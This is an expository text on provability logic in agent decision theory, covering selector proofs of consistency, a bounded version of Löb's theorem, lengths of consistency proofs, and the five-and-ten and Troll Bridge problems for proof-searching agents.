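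Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, attributes to Hilbert a different view of consistency, as an infinite series of statements of the form "d does not contain a contradiction", one for each derivation d. To prove the series, we need a procedure that turns any d into a proof of the statement about d, and a proof that the procedure always works. Artemov calls the combination a selector proof, and says mathematicians have long used such proofs without naming them.

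Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, describes a procedure of this kind that also covers set theory. In the case of PA:

1. Given d, collect the axioms that occur in it. There are finitely many.
2. Write out PA's proof that this finite set of axioms is consistent.
3. Conclude in PA that d is not a proof of 0=1.

The second step uses the same fact about finite sets of axioms as Feferman's formula. PA can also prove that the procedure gives a correct result for every d. Let F(d) be the sentence "d does not code a proof of ⊥". Then PA proves

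for every d, □F(d).

Artemov's result is that PA proves "for every d, □F(d)", whereas Con(PA) is "for every d, F(d)". Deriving Con(PA) from this result would require the premise "for every d, if □F(d), then F(d)". Since PA already proves □F(d) for every d, that premise is equivalent to Con(PA) itself. Grobner likewise concludes that one cannot turn the selector proof into a proof of the single consistency sentence, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

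*Provability of Consistency* (2026) defends the approach against two objections. The first is that a selector proof implicitly relies on the ordinary whole numbers. The paper replies that the argument takes place inside PA and treats d as arbitrary. The second is that the method is a disguised form of Shoenfield's ω-rule, which infers "F(x) for all x" when a program lists proofs of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. The paper replies that selector proofs never draw that inference. They do not let PA prove any new sentence, including Con(PA).

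This answers the objection, but it doesn't help the agent, because the agent responds only to theorems and a selector proof leaves T with the same theorems as before.

Whether the result should be called "PA proves its consistency" is more debatable. A much simpler procedure also meets the formal definition. Given d, it tests whether d is a proof of ⊥. If d is not, the record of the test can be turned into a proof of F(d). If d is, anything follows from the contradiction, including F(d). PA can prove that this procedure works. PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" can prove the same for its own proofs, although it also proves that it is inconsistent. So the existence of a selector proof in this formal sense is weak evidence of anything. Artemov's supporters can answer that the procedure with finite sets of axioms contains a real argument. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) recognizes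 such a distinction and warns that some of its own selector proofs may not be "contentual" in Artemov's sense.

If a series has a selector proof, each of its statements is provable, but *Properties of Selector Proofs* gives examples where each statement is provable and no selector proof exists. Kurahashi and Sinclaire proved that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA+1. PA does have selector proofs of consistency for some systems between PA and PA+1, which extend PA with consistency statements weaker than Con(PA).

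*The Provability of Consistency* also makes a claim that resembles Rischel's step from a proof to a fact. If PA proves that a program returns 0 on every input, we normally have to assume that PA is consistent to conclude that the program really does. The paper holds that we can now drop this assumption. But PA would have the same selector proof even if it were inconsistent, so somebody who doubts that PA's theorems about programs are true has no better reason to accept its theorem about the selector.

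For Löb's theorem to show that the agent takes the ten, T must prove "if T proves Q, then Q" as a single sentence. T does prove a separate conditional for each number n, "if n codes a proof of Q, then Q". If n codes such a proof, T proves Q and therefore the conditional. If n doesn't, T proves that it doesn't, and the conditional follows. But this reasoning works for every sentence, including 0=1, so if these separate conditionals were enough for Löb's theorem, T would prove that the agent takes the ten, but it would also prove 0=1.

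## What changes when the proof search has a length limit?

A program without an oracle has to stop searching at some point. Let □ₖX mean "T has a proof of X with at most k symbols". The default agent now takes the five if □ₖ holds for one of its three sentences, and otherwise takes the ten. Its code contains the number k, so each k gives a different agent and a different universe program that runs it. The sentences P, Q, A=5 and A=10 therefore depend on k too. (The agent as first printed had a limit on time. If it goes through texts in order of length, that is also a limit on length.)

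Every such agent runs a finite computation, so T can prove what the agent does by following the computation to its end. But the proof may be far longer than any the agent can examine.

### Löb's theorem for short proofs

Löb's theorem fails if we simply replace □ with □ₖ. If T is consistent, it can prove □ₖ⊥ → ⊥ by checking every text of at most k symbols and finding that none is a proof of ⊥, but it does not prove ⊥.

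Critch (2016) found a version that does hold, later published as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Let p(k) be a formula with one blank, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose T proves this single sentence:

for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).

Then there is a number k̂ such that T proves "p(k) for every k greater than k̂".

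The hypothesis has to be one sentence about all k because a single proof has a fixed length, which becomes small relative to the limit f(k) as k grows. This excludes the example with ⊥, where each k requires a longer proof in T. The function f has to be computable so that T can prove the value of f(k), and it has to grow so that the limit leaves room for the extra lines in Löb's argument.

To see how much room they need, take f(k) = k, which is the case that matters for the agent. Three facts about proof lengths are enough:

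- If T proves "X(k) for every k", then the proof of X(k) for a particular k costs a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of log k. We write k in binary, and a million has only 20 binary digits.
- If T has a proof of X with n symbols, it can prove that this text is a proof of X, using a number of symbols that is at most polynomial in n, meaning at most some fixed power of n, up to a constant factor. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, relies on the same fact.
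- Combining a proof of X → Y with a proof of X costs the sum of their lengths and a little more.

Now let m be (log k)², and use the diagonal lemma to build a sentence L(k) with the limit m inside it.

| Line | T proves, for every large enough k | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L(k) ↔ (□ₘL(k) → p(k)) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □ₘL(k) → □ₙp(k), where n is polynomial in m | the same steps as in Löb's proof, with lengths added up |
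| 3 | □ₘL(k) → □ₖp(k) | line 2, since n is less than k once k is large |
| 4 | □ₘL(k) → p(k) | line 3 and the hypothesis |
| 5 | L(k) | lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | □ₘL(k) | line 5 is one proof for all k, so each case costs a multiple of log k, which is eventually less than m |
| 7 | p(k) | lines 4 and 6 |

The proof uses two length limits, m for proofs of L(k) and k for proofs of p(k). The smaller limit, m, must be large enough to allow a proof of L(k), but small enough that the proof of p(k) in line 2 does not exceed k. Any m that grows faster than every multiple of log k is enough for line 6, and (log k)² also keeps n small enough for line 3. The threshold k̂ is the point from which both lines hold.

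### The default agent still takes the five

The original argument for □P → P used only the payoff of the five and the agent's response to a proof of P. The same argument works for □ₖ with any k, so T has a single proof of "for every k, □ₖP → P". By Critch's theorem, T proves P for every k greater than some k̂.

We still have to show that the agent finds a proof of P. The general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k symbols. Suppose the general proof has 50,000 symbols and k appears thirty times in the lines that apply it. For k = 1,000,000, the numerals add 600 symbols, and the whole proof fits easily within the limit. So for every large enough k, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the five.

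An agent with a very small length limit k does better. If k is less than the length of the three sentences, no proof of them fits within the limit, so the agent takes the ten.

Critch applied the theorem to programs in the prisoner's dilemma, where copies of FairBot with a length limit still cooperate. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a post on his blog, adds that IndignationBot still defects against everyone, even CooperateBot, and concludes that this sort of behaviour does not depend on infinite computing resources. The default agent's behaviour does not depend on them either.

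*Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (Stevens, 2016) raises an objection to such applications. In a non-standard model of PA, k̂ might be larger than every ordinary number. Two copies of FairBot would then need more steps to find their proof than any computer could carry out.

But k̂ is an ordinary number, which we can calculate from the lengths of actual proofs, as in lines 3 and 6 of the table. The agent searches through texts rather than working inside a model of PA, and one of the texts within its length limit is the proof of P for its own k.

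### What the argument for the ten now needs

The matching argument needs the strong reading with a length limit: if Q has a proof of at most k symbols, the agent takes the ten. Let Conₖ be the sentence ¬□ₖ⊥, "no contradiction has a proof of at most k symbols". The strong reading is roughly equivalent to Conₖ. To make this precise, let d be the number of symbols needed for a few routine lines about the two programs, which grows only with log k.

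Suppose the strong reading is false. Then Q has a proof of at most k symbols, but the agent takes the five, so one of its three sentences also has such a proof. Together, the two proofs yield a contradiction in at most 2k + d symbols. Conversely, suppose ⊥ has a proof of at most k − d symbols. Adding a line or two turns it into a proof of Q or a proof of P, each within the limit k. The agent then takes the five even though Q has a proof within the limit, so the strong reading is false.

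The strong reading therefore follows from consistency up to 2k + d symbols and implies consistency up to k − d symbols. If T is consistent, both consistency statements are true, and T can prove them. So for any particular k, T can now prove the step that it could not prove for the agent with an oracle.

The simplest proof of Conₖ is very long. Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that even a very weak theory can prove such a statement by checking the potential proofs one by one, but that their number grows exponentially with the limit. With an alphabet of twenty symbols and a limit of 100, there are more than 10¹³⁰ texts to check.

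### How short can a proof of finite consistency be?

In 1979, Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest proof of Conₖ in T has at least k^ε symbols, for some positive ε, and asked whether a polynomial number of symbols is enough. Pudlák later proved that it is for many theories, including PA.

In Pudlák's statement, the lower bound holds for every consistent theory T that contains a certain weak arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognize in polynomial time. The upper bound also requires T to have finitely many axioms and to be able to code finite sequences of its objects. PA has infinitely many axioms, because it has an induction axiom for each formula. But Pudlák's upper bound extends to theories whose axioms follow a suitable pattern, including PA and ZF, which is standard set theory without the axiom of choice.

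The upper bound comes from proving consistency with a definition of truth. A proof of at most k symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and T can define truth for those. T can then prove that the axioms used in such a proof are true, that the rules lead only from truths to truths, and that ⊥ is not true, so no such proof ends in ⊥. The definition changes with k, so this method gives a separate proof for each k. Without a length limit, the method would require a definition of truth for all sentences of T, which T cannot express.

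Friedman and Pudlák proved the lower bound by adapting Gödel's argument to a sentence that in effect means "I do not have a T-proof of at most n symbols". If T is consistent, this sentence is true and every T-proof of it has more than n symbols. The sentence can be derived in a few steps from a finite consistency statement, so that statement cannot have a very short proof either.

Pudlák later narrowed the gap between the two bounds for proof systems that allow naming an object after proving that it exists. The lower bound becomes a multiple of k/(log k)². The upper bound becomes a multiple of k for theories that have finitely many axioms and can code sequences.

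These results concern what T can prove about its own short proofs. If the agent instead searches for proofs in T+1, the finite statements needed for the argument for the ten are about T+1. If T+1 is consistent, T can still prove each of them by checking every short text, but Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of them. A proof of this conjecture would also show that P is not equal to NP, which is an open problem.

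*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains why the conjectured bounds matter through an imaginary sceptic, Ulphia, who considers only finite statements of consistency meaningful. She trusts only some system weaker than PA, and asks whether it is pointless to look for a contradiction in PA. If the bounds hold for the system she trusts, any proof she accepts rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

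However, proofs of finite consistency do not always have to be longer for a stronger theory. Freund and Pakhomov show that PA has polynomial-length proofs of finite consistency for PA plus an axiom called slow consistency. This axiom states that a numbered part of PA is consistent whenever a certain extremely fast-growing function has a value at that part's number. PA cannot prove that the function always has a value. It also cannot prove slow consistency, although slow consistency is weaker than Con(PA).

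### One proof for every limit

Critch's theorem requires a single proof in T of "for every k, □ₖQ → Q". By the comparison above, T would then also prove "for every k, Conₖ". Since every proof has some finite length, this statement is equivalent to Con(T), which a consistent T does not prove.

Restricting Critch's conclusion to large k does not help. "Conₖ for every k greater than a million" is still equivalent to Con(T), because a ten-symbol proof of a contradiction is also a proof of at most two million symbols.

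Friedman's bound leads to the same result. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that if T proved "for every k, Conₖ", then each Conₖ would have a proof whose length grew only with log k. For large k, that length is less than k^ε. Pudlák describes this way of proving Gödel's theorem as "certainly not natural" but occasionally useful.

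T does prove "for every k, □Conₖ", meaning that each Conₖ has a T-proof. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a program can construct proofs of Con₁, Con₂, Con₃ and so on in polynomial time, and a weak arithmetic proves that every one of them is a valid T-proof. To derive "for every k, Conₖ", T would also need the principle that, for every k, if T proves Conₖ then Conₖ is true, as with Artemov's selector proofs.

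Suppose we have a list of T-proofs of the finite consistency statements for T+1. If T+1 is consistent, it can't prove that every item on the list is a T-proof of the corresponding statement, so T can't prove this either. T+1 includes Con(T), which is enough to conclude that T's theorems of this form are true. If T+1 could verify the list, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

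At a fixed k, T does prove □ₖQ → Q, and we can use the table for Critch's theorem to bound the length of that proof. If T proves □ₖX → X in fewer than about k^ε symbols, for a suitable ε, then we can choose m so that every step in the table fits, and T proves X. Taking ⊥ for X gives Friedman's lower bound again. When the default agent takes the five, T refutes Q, so taking Q for X shows that a consistent T has no such short proof of □ₖQ → Q.

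The missing step thus has a proof for every k, but each proof is too long for Löb's argument. A proof could still be shorter than k, since k^ε is smaller than k when ε is less than 1. The default agent would act the same way even if it found such a proof, because it does not respond to proofs of the missing step.

### A fact just outside the agent's limit

For the maximizing agent, the length of the relevant proof is almost exactly at the limit. In the simplest case, the list of utilities is 10, 5, 0 and the agent checks the five first. In each check, the agent now searches for a proof of at most k symbols, where k is large enough for the easy proof that the ten pays ten. The agent takes the five if it finds a proof of A=5 → U=10. Otherwise, the next check succeeds and it takes the ten.

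Suppose T had a proof of A=10 with at most k − d symbols:

1. A few more lines turn it into a proof of A=5 → U=10 with at most k symbols, since A is not 5.
2. The agent finds this proof at its first check and takes the five.
3. T can follow the agent's finite run and prove A=5.
4. T has now proved both A=10 and A=5, so it is inconsistent.

Similarly, if the agent found any other proof of A=5 → U=10 within its limit, it would take the five and get 5. T could prove both of these facts by following the run, and together they contradict the conditional. So if T is consistent, the first check fails and the agent takes the ten. T can also prove that the agent takes the ten by following the run, but this proof must be longer than k − d symbols.

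A proof of A=10 need not be as long as the full record of the search. If the first check succeeded, T would have a contradiction of length at most polynomial in k. The contradiction would combine the proof the agent found with a verification that this proof makes the agent take the five. A=10 therefore follows from a finite consistency statement for T with a limit somewhat larger than k, and by Pudlák's upper bound, PA has a proof of that statement of polynomial length.

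For a consistent PA and large k, the lengths compare as follows:

| Sentence | Length of its shortest proof |
|---|---|
| A=5, for the default agent | at most a fixed number plus a multiple of log k |
| Conₖ | at least k^ε, at most polynomial in k |
| A=10, for the maximizing agent that checks the five first | more than k − d, at most polynomial in k |

With an oracle, the agent took the ten, but T could not prove that it did. With a length limit, T can prove it, but the agent stops searching before it finds a proof that would make it take the five. Raising the limit to include the proof about the old agent changes the agent's code, and the proof that the new agent takes the ten is longer than the new limit. T still can't prove that the agent takes the ten for every large enough limit k, because that statement is equivalent to Con(T).

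With a length limit, it is also enough to assume that T is consistent to show that the agent takes the ten. Consistency was not enough with an oracle and 100 on the list, because T could not prove that an earlier check had failed. When every check has a limit, T can prove that a check failed as well as that it succeeded. If the agent acted on a proof that some bill pays 100, T would therefore also prove the amount the agent actually got, which is not 100, and T would be inconsistent.

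The same holds for the chicken rule. If the agent takes an action because it found a proof that it doesn't, T can now prove that the agent takes it, so T is inconsistent. But the designer has to give the rule a slightly higher limit than the search for utilities. If a proof of A=10 → U=0 has exactly k symbols, it takes a few more lines to extend it to a proof that the agent doesn't take the ten, and a rule with the same limit could miss that longer proof.

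### Who chooses the limit?

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev complained that the length limit in an earlier design was "a magic constant" in the code that could not be derived from the universe program alone. He preferred the oracle partly because it removed this constant.

The default agent takes the ten if the limit k is tiny and the five if k is large. The maximizing agent, by contrast, can take the five because k is too small. Suppose the universe runs a long calculation before it pays 10, so that the shortest proof of A=10 → U=10 has a million symbols. An agent with a limit of 100,000 symbols does not find that proof, so it goes down to the next utility, finds the short proof that the five pays 5, and takes the five.

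The exact value of k matters less than Slepnev's phrase suggests. In a given universe, the default agent takes the same bill under every limit above some threshold, and the same is true of the maximizing agent if T is consistent. But the threshold depends on the universe, and no general method can calculate a sufficient limit. If a program could calculate, for any sentence, how many symbols are enough for a proof if there is one, we could decide whether T proves the sentence by checking all texts up to that length, but no program can decide this for every sentence if T is consistent.

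Simply removing the limit does not work either. If T is consistent, there is no proof that the five pays 10, so without a limit or an oracle the maximizing agent would search for one forever and never finish its first check. It could run all its checks in parallel and act on the first proof it finds, but its choice would then depend on the order of the search.

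## Can the missing proof of consistency cost the agent a good outcome?

In five-and-ten, the maximizing agent takes the ten even when T cannot prove that it does. The ten pays 10 whether or not T is consistent, so the agent can prove all it needs without proving that T is consistent. If a payoff depends on the consistency of T, the agent can end up with a worse outcome because T cannot prove its own consistency.

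*Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) describes such a case and credits its results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the basic version means that the agent's proof system is inconsistent. The agent can instead take a worse route through the stream.

```
U():
    if A() = cross and T proves a contradiction: return -10
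    if A() = cross: return 10
    otherwise: return 0
```

If T is consistent, a program whose only instruction is "cross" gets 10.

### Why the agent stays off the bridge

Suppose the maximizing agent has the list 10, 0, −10 and at each utility checks crossing before staying.

| Check | T must prove | This is equivalent to | If T proves it, the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A=cross → U=10 | A=cross → Con(T) | crosses |
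| 2 | A=stay → U=10 | A=cross | stays |
| 3 | A=cross → U=0 | A=stay | crosses |
| 4 | A=stay → U=0 | a theorem of T | stays |

The third check never matters, because if T proves A=stay, it also proves the sentence in the first check. So the agent crosses exactly when T proves that crossing yields 10.

Let B be the sentence "A=cross → U=−10", which means that crossing is bad. T proves it as follows:

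| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A=cross ↔ □(A=cross → U=10) | the agent's code |
| 2 | (□B and A=cross) → □(A=stay) | line 1, since U cannot be both 10 and −10 |
| 3 | A=cross → □(A=cross) | line 1, since T can check the proof that made the agent cross |
| 4 | (□B and A=cross) → □⊥ | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | (□B and A=cross) → U=−10 | line 4 and the universe's code |
| 6 | □B → B | line 5 |
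| 7 | B | line 6, Löb's theorem |

Demski's version supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that supposition. A commenter objected that this is not valid in general, since T can prove X → (□B → B) without proving X → B. The table avoids the problem because crossing is already the "if" part of B, so line 6 depends on no supposition.

T can also reach B without supposing that it has a proof of B. If the agent crosses, T has proved that crossing implies Con(T). By line 3, T also proves that the agent crosses, so it proves Con(T), and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent T proves everything, including the sentence in the first check, so the agent crosses. Hence

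A=cross ↔ □⊥.

The chain of worlds gives the same answer:

| World | □(A=cross → U=10) | □⊥ | Action | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | cross | −10 |
| 2 and above | false | false | stay | 0 |

If T is consistent, the agent stays and gets 0, although it could have had 10.

### What the troll changes

As in the argument for the ten, T cannot prove Con(T). The maximizing agent in five-and-ten did not need Con(T), but here the agent needs the conditional A=cross → U=10. T cannot prove that conditional without Con(T), because the troll penalizes crossing if T is inconsistent.

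The proof of B also differs from the spurious proofs about the ten because it does not depend on T refuting the action. T proves that crossing pays −10 without proving that the agent stays, since A=stay is equivalent to Con(T). The chicken rule is therefore not triggered. If Slepnev's agent tests crossing first and T is sound, it finds −10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so it stays.

Giving the agent a stronger system doesn't help, because Demski's troll tests whichever system the agent uses. If the agent searches T+1, the troll tests T+1, and the agent stays for the same reason as before. The stronger system would help if the troll went on testing T. The agent would then have Con(T) as an axiom, so it would prove that crossing pays 10, cross, and get 10.

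Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the problem either. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents the same mathematics without the troll, with payoffs of 10, 0 and 5. It gives a counterexample to a conjecture by Garrabrant, which says roughly that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not ψ", then ψ would really happen if φ were true.

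Suppose the agent searches proofs of up to n symbols. The length of the proof that crossing leads to the bad outcome grows only with log n. T can also prove that crossing leads to the good outcome, because running the agent shows that it doesn't cross, but any such proof is longer than n symbols. The conjecture therefore implies that crossing would really lead to the bad outcome, which the post regards as the wrong answer.

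### An agent that crosses safely

A commenter named Stuart noticed that the argument depends heavily on the agent's code, especially on what the agent does when all its searches fail. The order of the checks matters just as much. Suppose the agent checks staying before crossing at each utility, and everything else stays the same.

If T is inconsistent, the very first check succeeds and this agent stays. T can prove that from the code, so T proves A=cross → Con(T), and therefore that crossing pays 10. The agent then crosses unless the check for staying succeeds first, which happens only if T proves A=cross:

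A=cross ↔ ¬□(A=cross).

This is a Gödel sentence, equivalent to Con(T). If T is consistent, the agent crosses safely and collects 10. Crossing is now a sign that T is consistent, whereas for the other agent it was a sign that T is inconsistent.

When Stuart proposed an algorithm that leaves the order of actions open, Demski replied that the Löbian proof still works, but his reply has a gap. He shows that T proves "T proves A=cross", then proceeds as if T proved A=cross. This step is valid if T is sound, but the argument has to be carried out inside T, where we cannot assume that T is sound.

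Demski has a better reply. The troll is meant to punish crossing for a dumb reason, so if the agent changes, we may adjust the troll to match. Let the troll blow up the bridge if the agent crosses even though T proves that it doesn't. A program that always crosses still gets 10 if T is consistent. The chain of worlds gives these results for a sound T:

| Action checked first | The troll destroys the bridge under a crossing agent if | The agent |
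|---|---|---|
| crossing | T is inconsistent | stays and gets 0 |
| staying | T is inconsistent | crosses and gets 10 |
| crossing | T proves that the agent stays | stays and gets 0 |
| staying | T proves that the agent stays | stays and gets 0 |

In the last row, the agent crosses only at world 2, where T is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. It crosses there despite a proof that it won't, so the troll acts. That one world is enough for T to prove that crossing is bad.

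### Is the agent's reasoning wrong?

In the purely logical version, Demski objects to the agent's certainty, not its decision. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that the bridge is safe, so it predictably stays away. But he thinks it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it proves that the bridge would blow up, using reasoning that treats crossing as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent.

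The agent with a pointer to itself also stays, but without ever concluding that the bridge would explode. It looks for a proof of what the universe returns when a modified agent simply crosses. The answer is 10 if T is consistent and −10 otherwise, so a sound T proves neither. The agent stays because staying provably pays 0 and nothing provably pays more.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture* locates the mistake in the step from "the agent crosses" to "its proof search succeeded". This step is logically valid, but it goes from an effect to its cause, because the search causes the action. When we ask what would happen if somebody acted differently, we normally hold the causes of the action fixed and follow only its effects. According to the post, nobody yet had a good way to do the same with purely logical facts.

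Demski compares the case to the smoking lesion, a standard problem in which a lesion both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In evidential decision theory, people evaluate an action by what they would expect on learning that they had taken it. The theory therefore seems to imply that they should not smoke, although quitting does nothing about the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency plays the role of the lesion because it makes both the agent cross and the troll act.

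Several commenters thought the agent was right. One summarized the agent's reasoning this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that this reasoning is not obviously pathological, but he did not find it obviously sane either.

Demski's worry is circularity, which he illustrated with chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player then reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so anyone who makes this move will bungle it. The commenter replied that this can be sensible for someone whose skill varies from day to day. Demski agreed that such a player can reasonably expect more bad moves after a move that looks bad, but he still rejected the inference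 when the move looks bad *only* because of the bad moves expected to follow it.

By that standard, the proof-searching agent has a fair defence, because the shorter proof above never assumes that crossing is bad. It starts from the agent's own rule, which lets the agent cross only if it has a proof of something that a consistent T cannot prove. Demski himself said he could imagine classing this agent as sane.

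Another commenter said that anyone who knows the source code and sees this agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use the same conditional to decide whether to step onto it. Demski agreed, and said that this was the problem he was pointing at. The agent that checks staying first supports the distinction, because it faces the same bridge and troll and crosses safely. The danger in the first agent's conditional therefore comes from that agent's code.

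One commenter questioned whether a ban on reasoning from actions back to their causes forbids too much, and gave the example of a bridge that is safe exactly when there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved that the bridge is safe, so the bridge is safe. This reasoning seems harmless, but the ban would rule it out. The reply was that the agent doesn't need it, because "The bridge is safe" is a Henkin sentence, which T proves without mentioning what the agent does.

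### Agents that weigh the risk

A defence based on the need for proof does not apply to an agent that can take a calculated risk. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its own system has the defect that sets off the troll. Crossing then seems to have an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, compared with 0 for staying.

Demski's probabilistic agent assigns probability 0 to anything that T refutes. Under a version of the chicken rule, it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and stays if it assigns probability 0 to staying. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

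The Löbian argument works here too:

1. Suppose T proves B, that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent believes what T proves, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't have crossed for the higher expected utility.
3. So it crossed because it gave crossing probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. T can follow these steps, so it proves □B → B and, by Löb's theorem, B.

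The agent is therefore certain that crossing yields −10, and it stays. It would give up the 10 even if the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001, because it treats the bad outcome as certain instead of weighing a small risk against a large gain. Demski regards this as an outright mistake, and the agent's choice is much harder to defend here than in the purely logical case.

Armstrong's observation about probabilistic reasoning, on which Demski and colleagues build, doesn't rescue this agent, because its probabilities are tied to what T proves.

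Andrew Jacob Sauer objected that an agent confident, but not certain, of its consistency would cross because the expected utility was positive. Surviving would also give it some outside evidence that it was consistent. Demski answered that a proof is still valid for an uncertain agent, so once it sees the Löbian proof, it is no longer uncertain about crossing. Sauer replied that such an agent doesn't need a proof to cross, only a high enough expected utility. Demski then added the probabilistic argument to his post.

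A sharper objection later in the thread was that a real agent has not seen every proof in T, so it might cross even though T proves B. If □ instead means "the agent's search finds a proof", the ordinary Löb's theorem does not apply, because the search covers only finitely many proofs. Demski pointed to Critch's version of the theorem for bounded proofs and said that it would need further assumptions. This reply is plausible for an agent that fully believes every proof within its length limit. As with the default agent's five, the step from "the agent finds a proof of B" to B follows from the code, by one argument that covers every limit.

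Random exploration doesn't solve the problem either. Demski considers it closely related to the chicken rule, since both make an agent take actions that it would otherwise rule out. In the version of the problem for exploring agents, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore, and a similar proof leads the agent to stay.

He also claims that the argument works for an agent based on logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time. Such an agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. Demski's post omits the proof of this claim.

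The claim about logical induction is less secure than the argument for the agent above. In the comments on an earlier post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017), a reader asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth wanted to cross. Demski expected that trader to lose its influence immediately if the market gives a sentence probability 1 as soon as it is proved. If the probability only moves towards 1 quickly, he could see how that might block the argument, and he thought somebody should check it more thoroughly.

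An agent that learns only by trial and error, without logical reasoning, can also fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration. But it will cross if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough. Demski therefore doesn't count this as a real Troll Bridge, in which the agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs.

### Could the agent expect a safe crossing anyway?

A commenter suggested that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof, or return to its earlier beliefs after finding it. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other beliefs had become reliable. He also disliked letting the agent follow logic loosely. That might happen to block the proof, but then making the agent follow logic more strictly would improve its beliefs but worsen its decisions.

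*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) proposes separating two kinds of expectation. A conditional expectation is what the agent would expect on learning that it had crossed, and must be consistent with proofs. A counterfactual expectation is what the agent uses to choose. Demski had argued that the two must agree, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose money. He proposes that they should agree in real situations without the agent calculating one from the other, so that they can differ inside a supposition.

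Suppose an agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and suppose, as the Löbian argument does, that T proves that crossing yields −10. The conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but the agent decides by the counterfactual expectation, so it crosses for an acceptable reason. The troll does nothing, and the agent gets 10. The step from □B to B therefore fails, so there is no Löbian proof. Without that proof, the conditional expectation can also be 10, so in reality the two expectations agree and nobody can exploit a difference between them.

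In this example, the right numbers are entered by hand. A commenter asked how the agent was supposed to reason about the counterfactual, and rejected an unrevisable belief in 10 as an answer. Demski wanted the agent to learn its counterfactual expectations from experience, for instance by crossing many similar bridges, but he said in 2021 that he had not yet worked out how to do this.

A troll could also punish any agent whose two kinds of expectation differ. Demski replied that such a troll would blow up the bridge under any agent that doesn't decide the way evidential decision theory does. Since evidential agents don't cross, no agent could cross safely, and not crossing would be the right choice.
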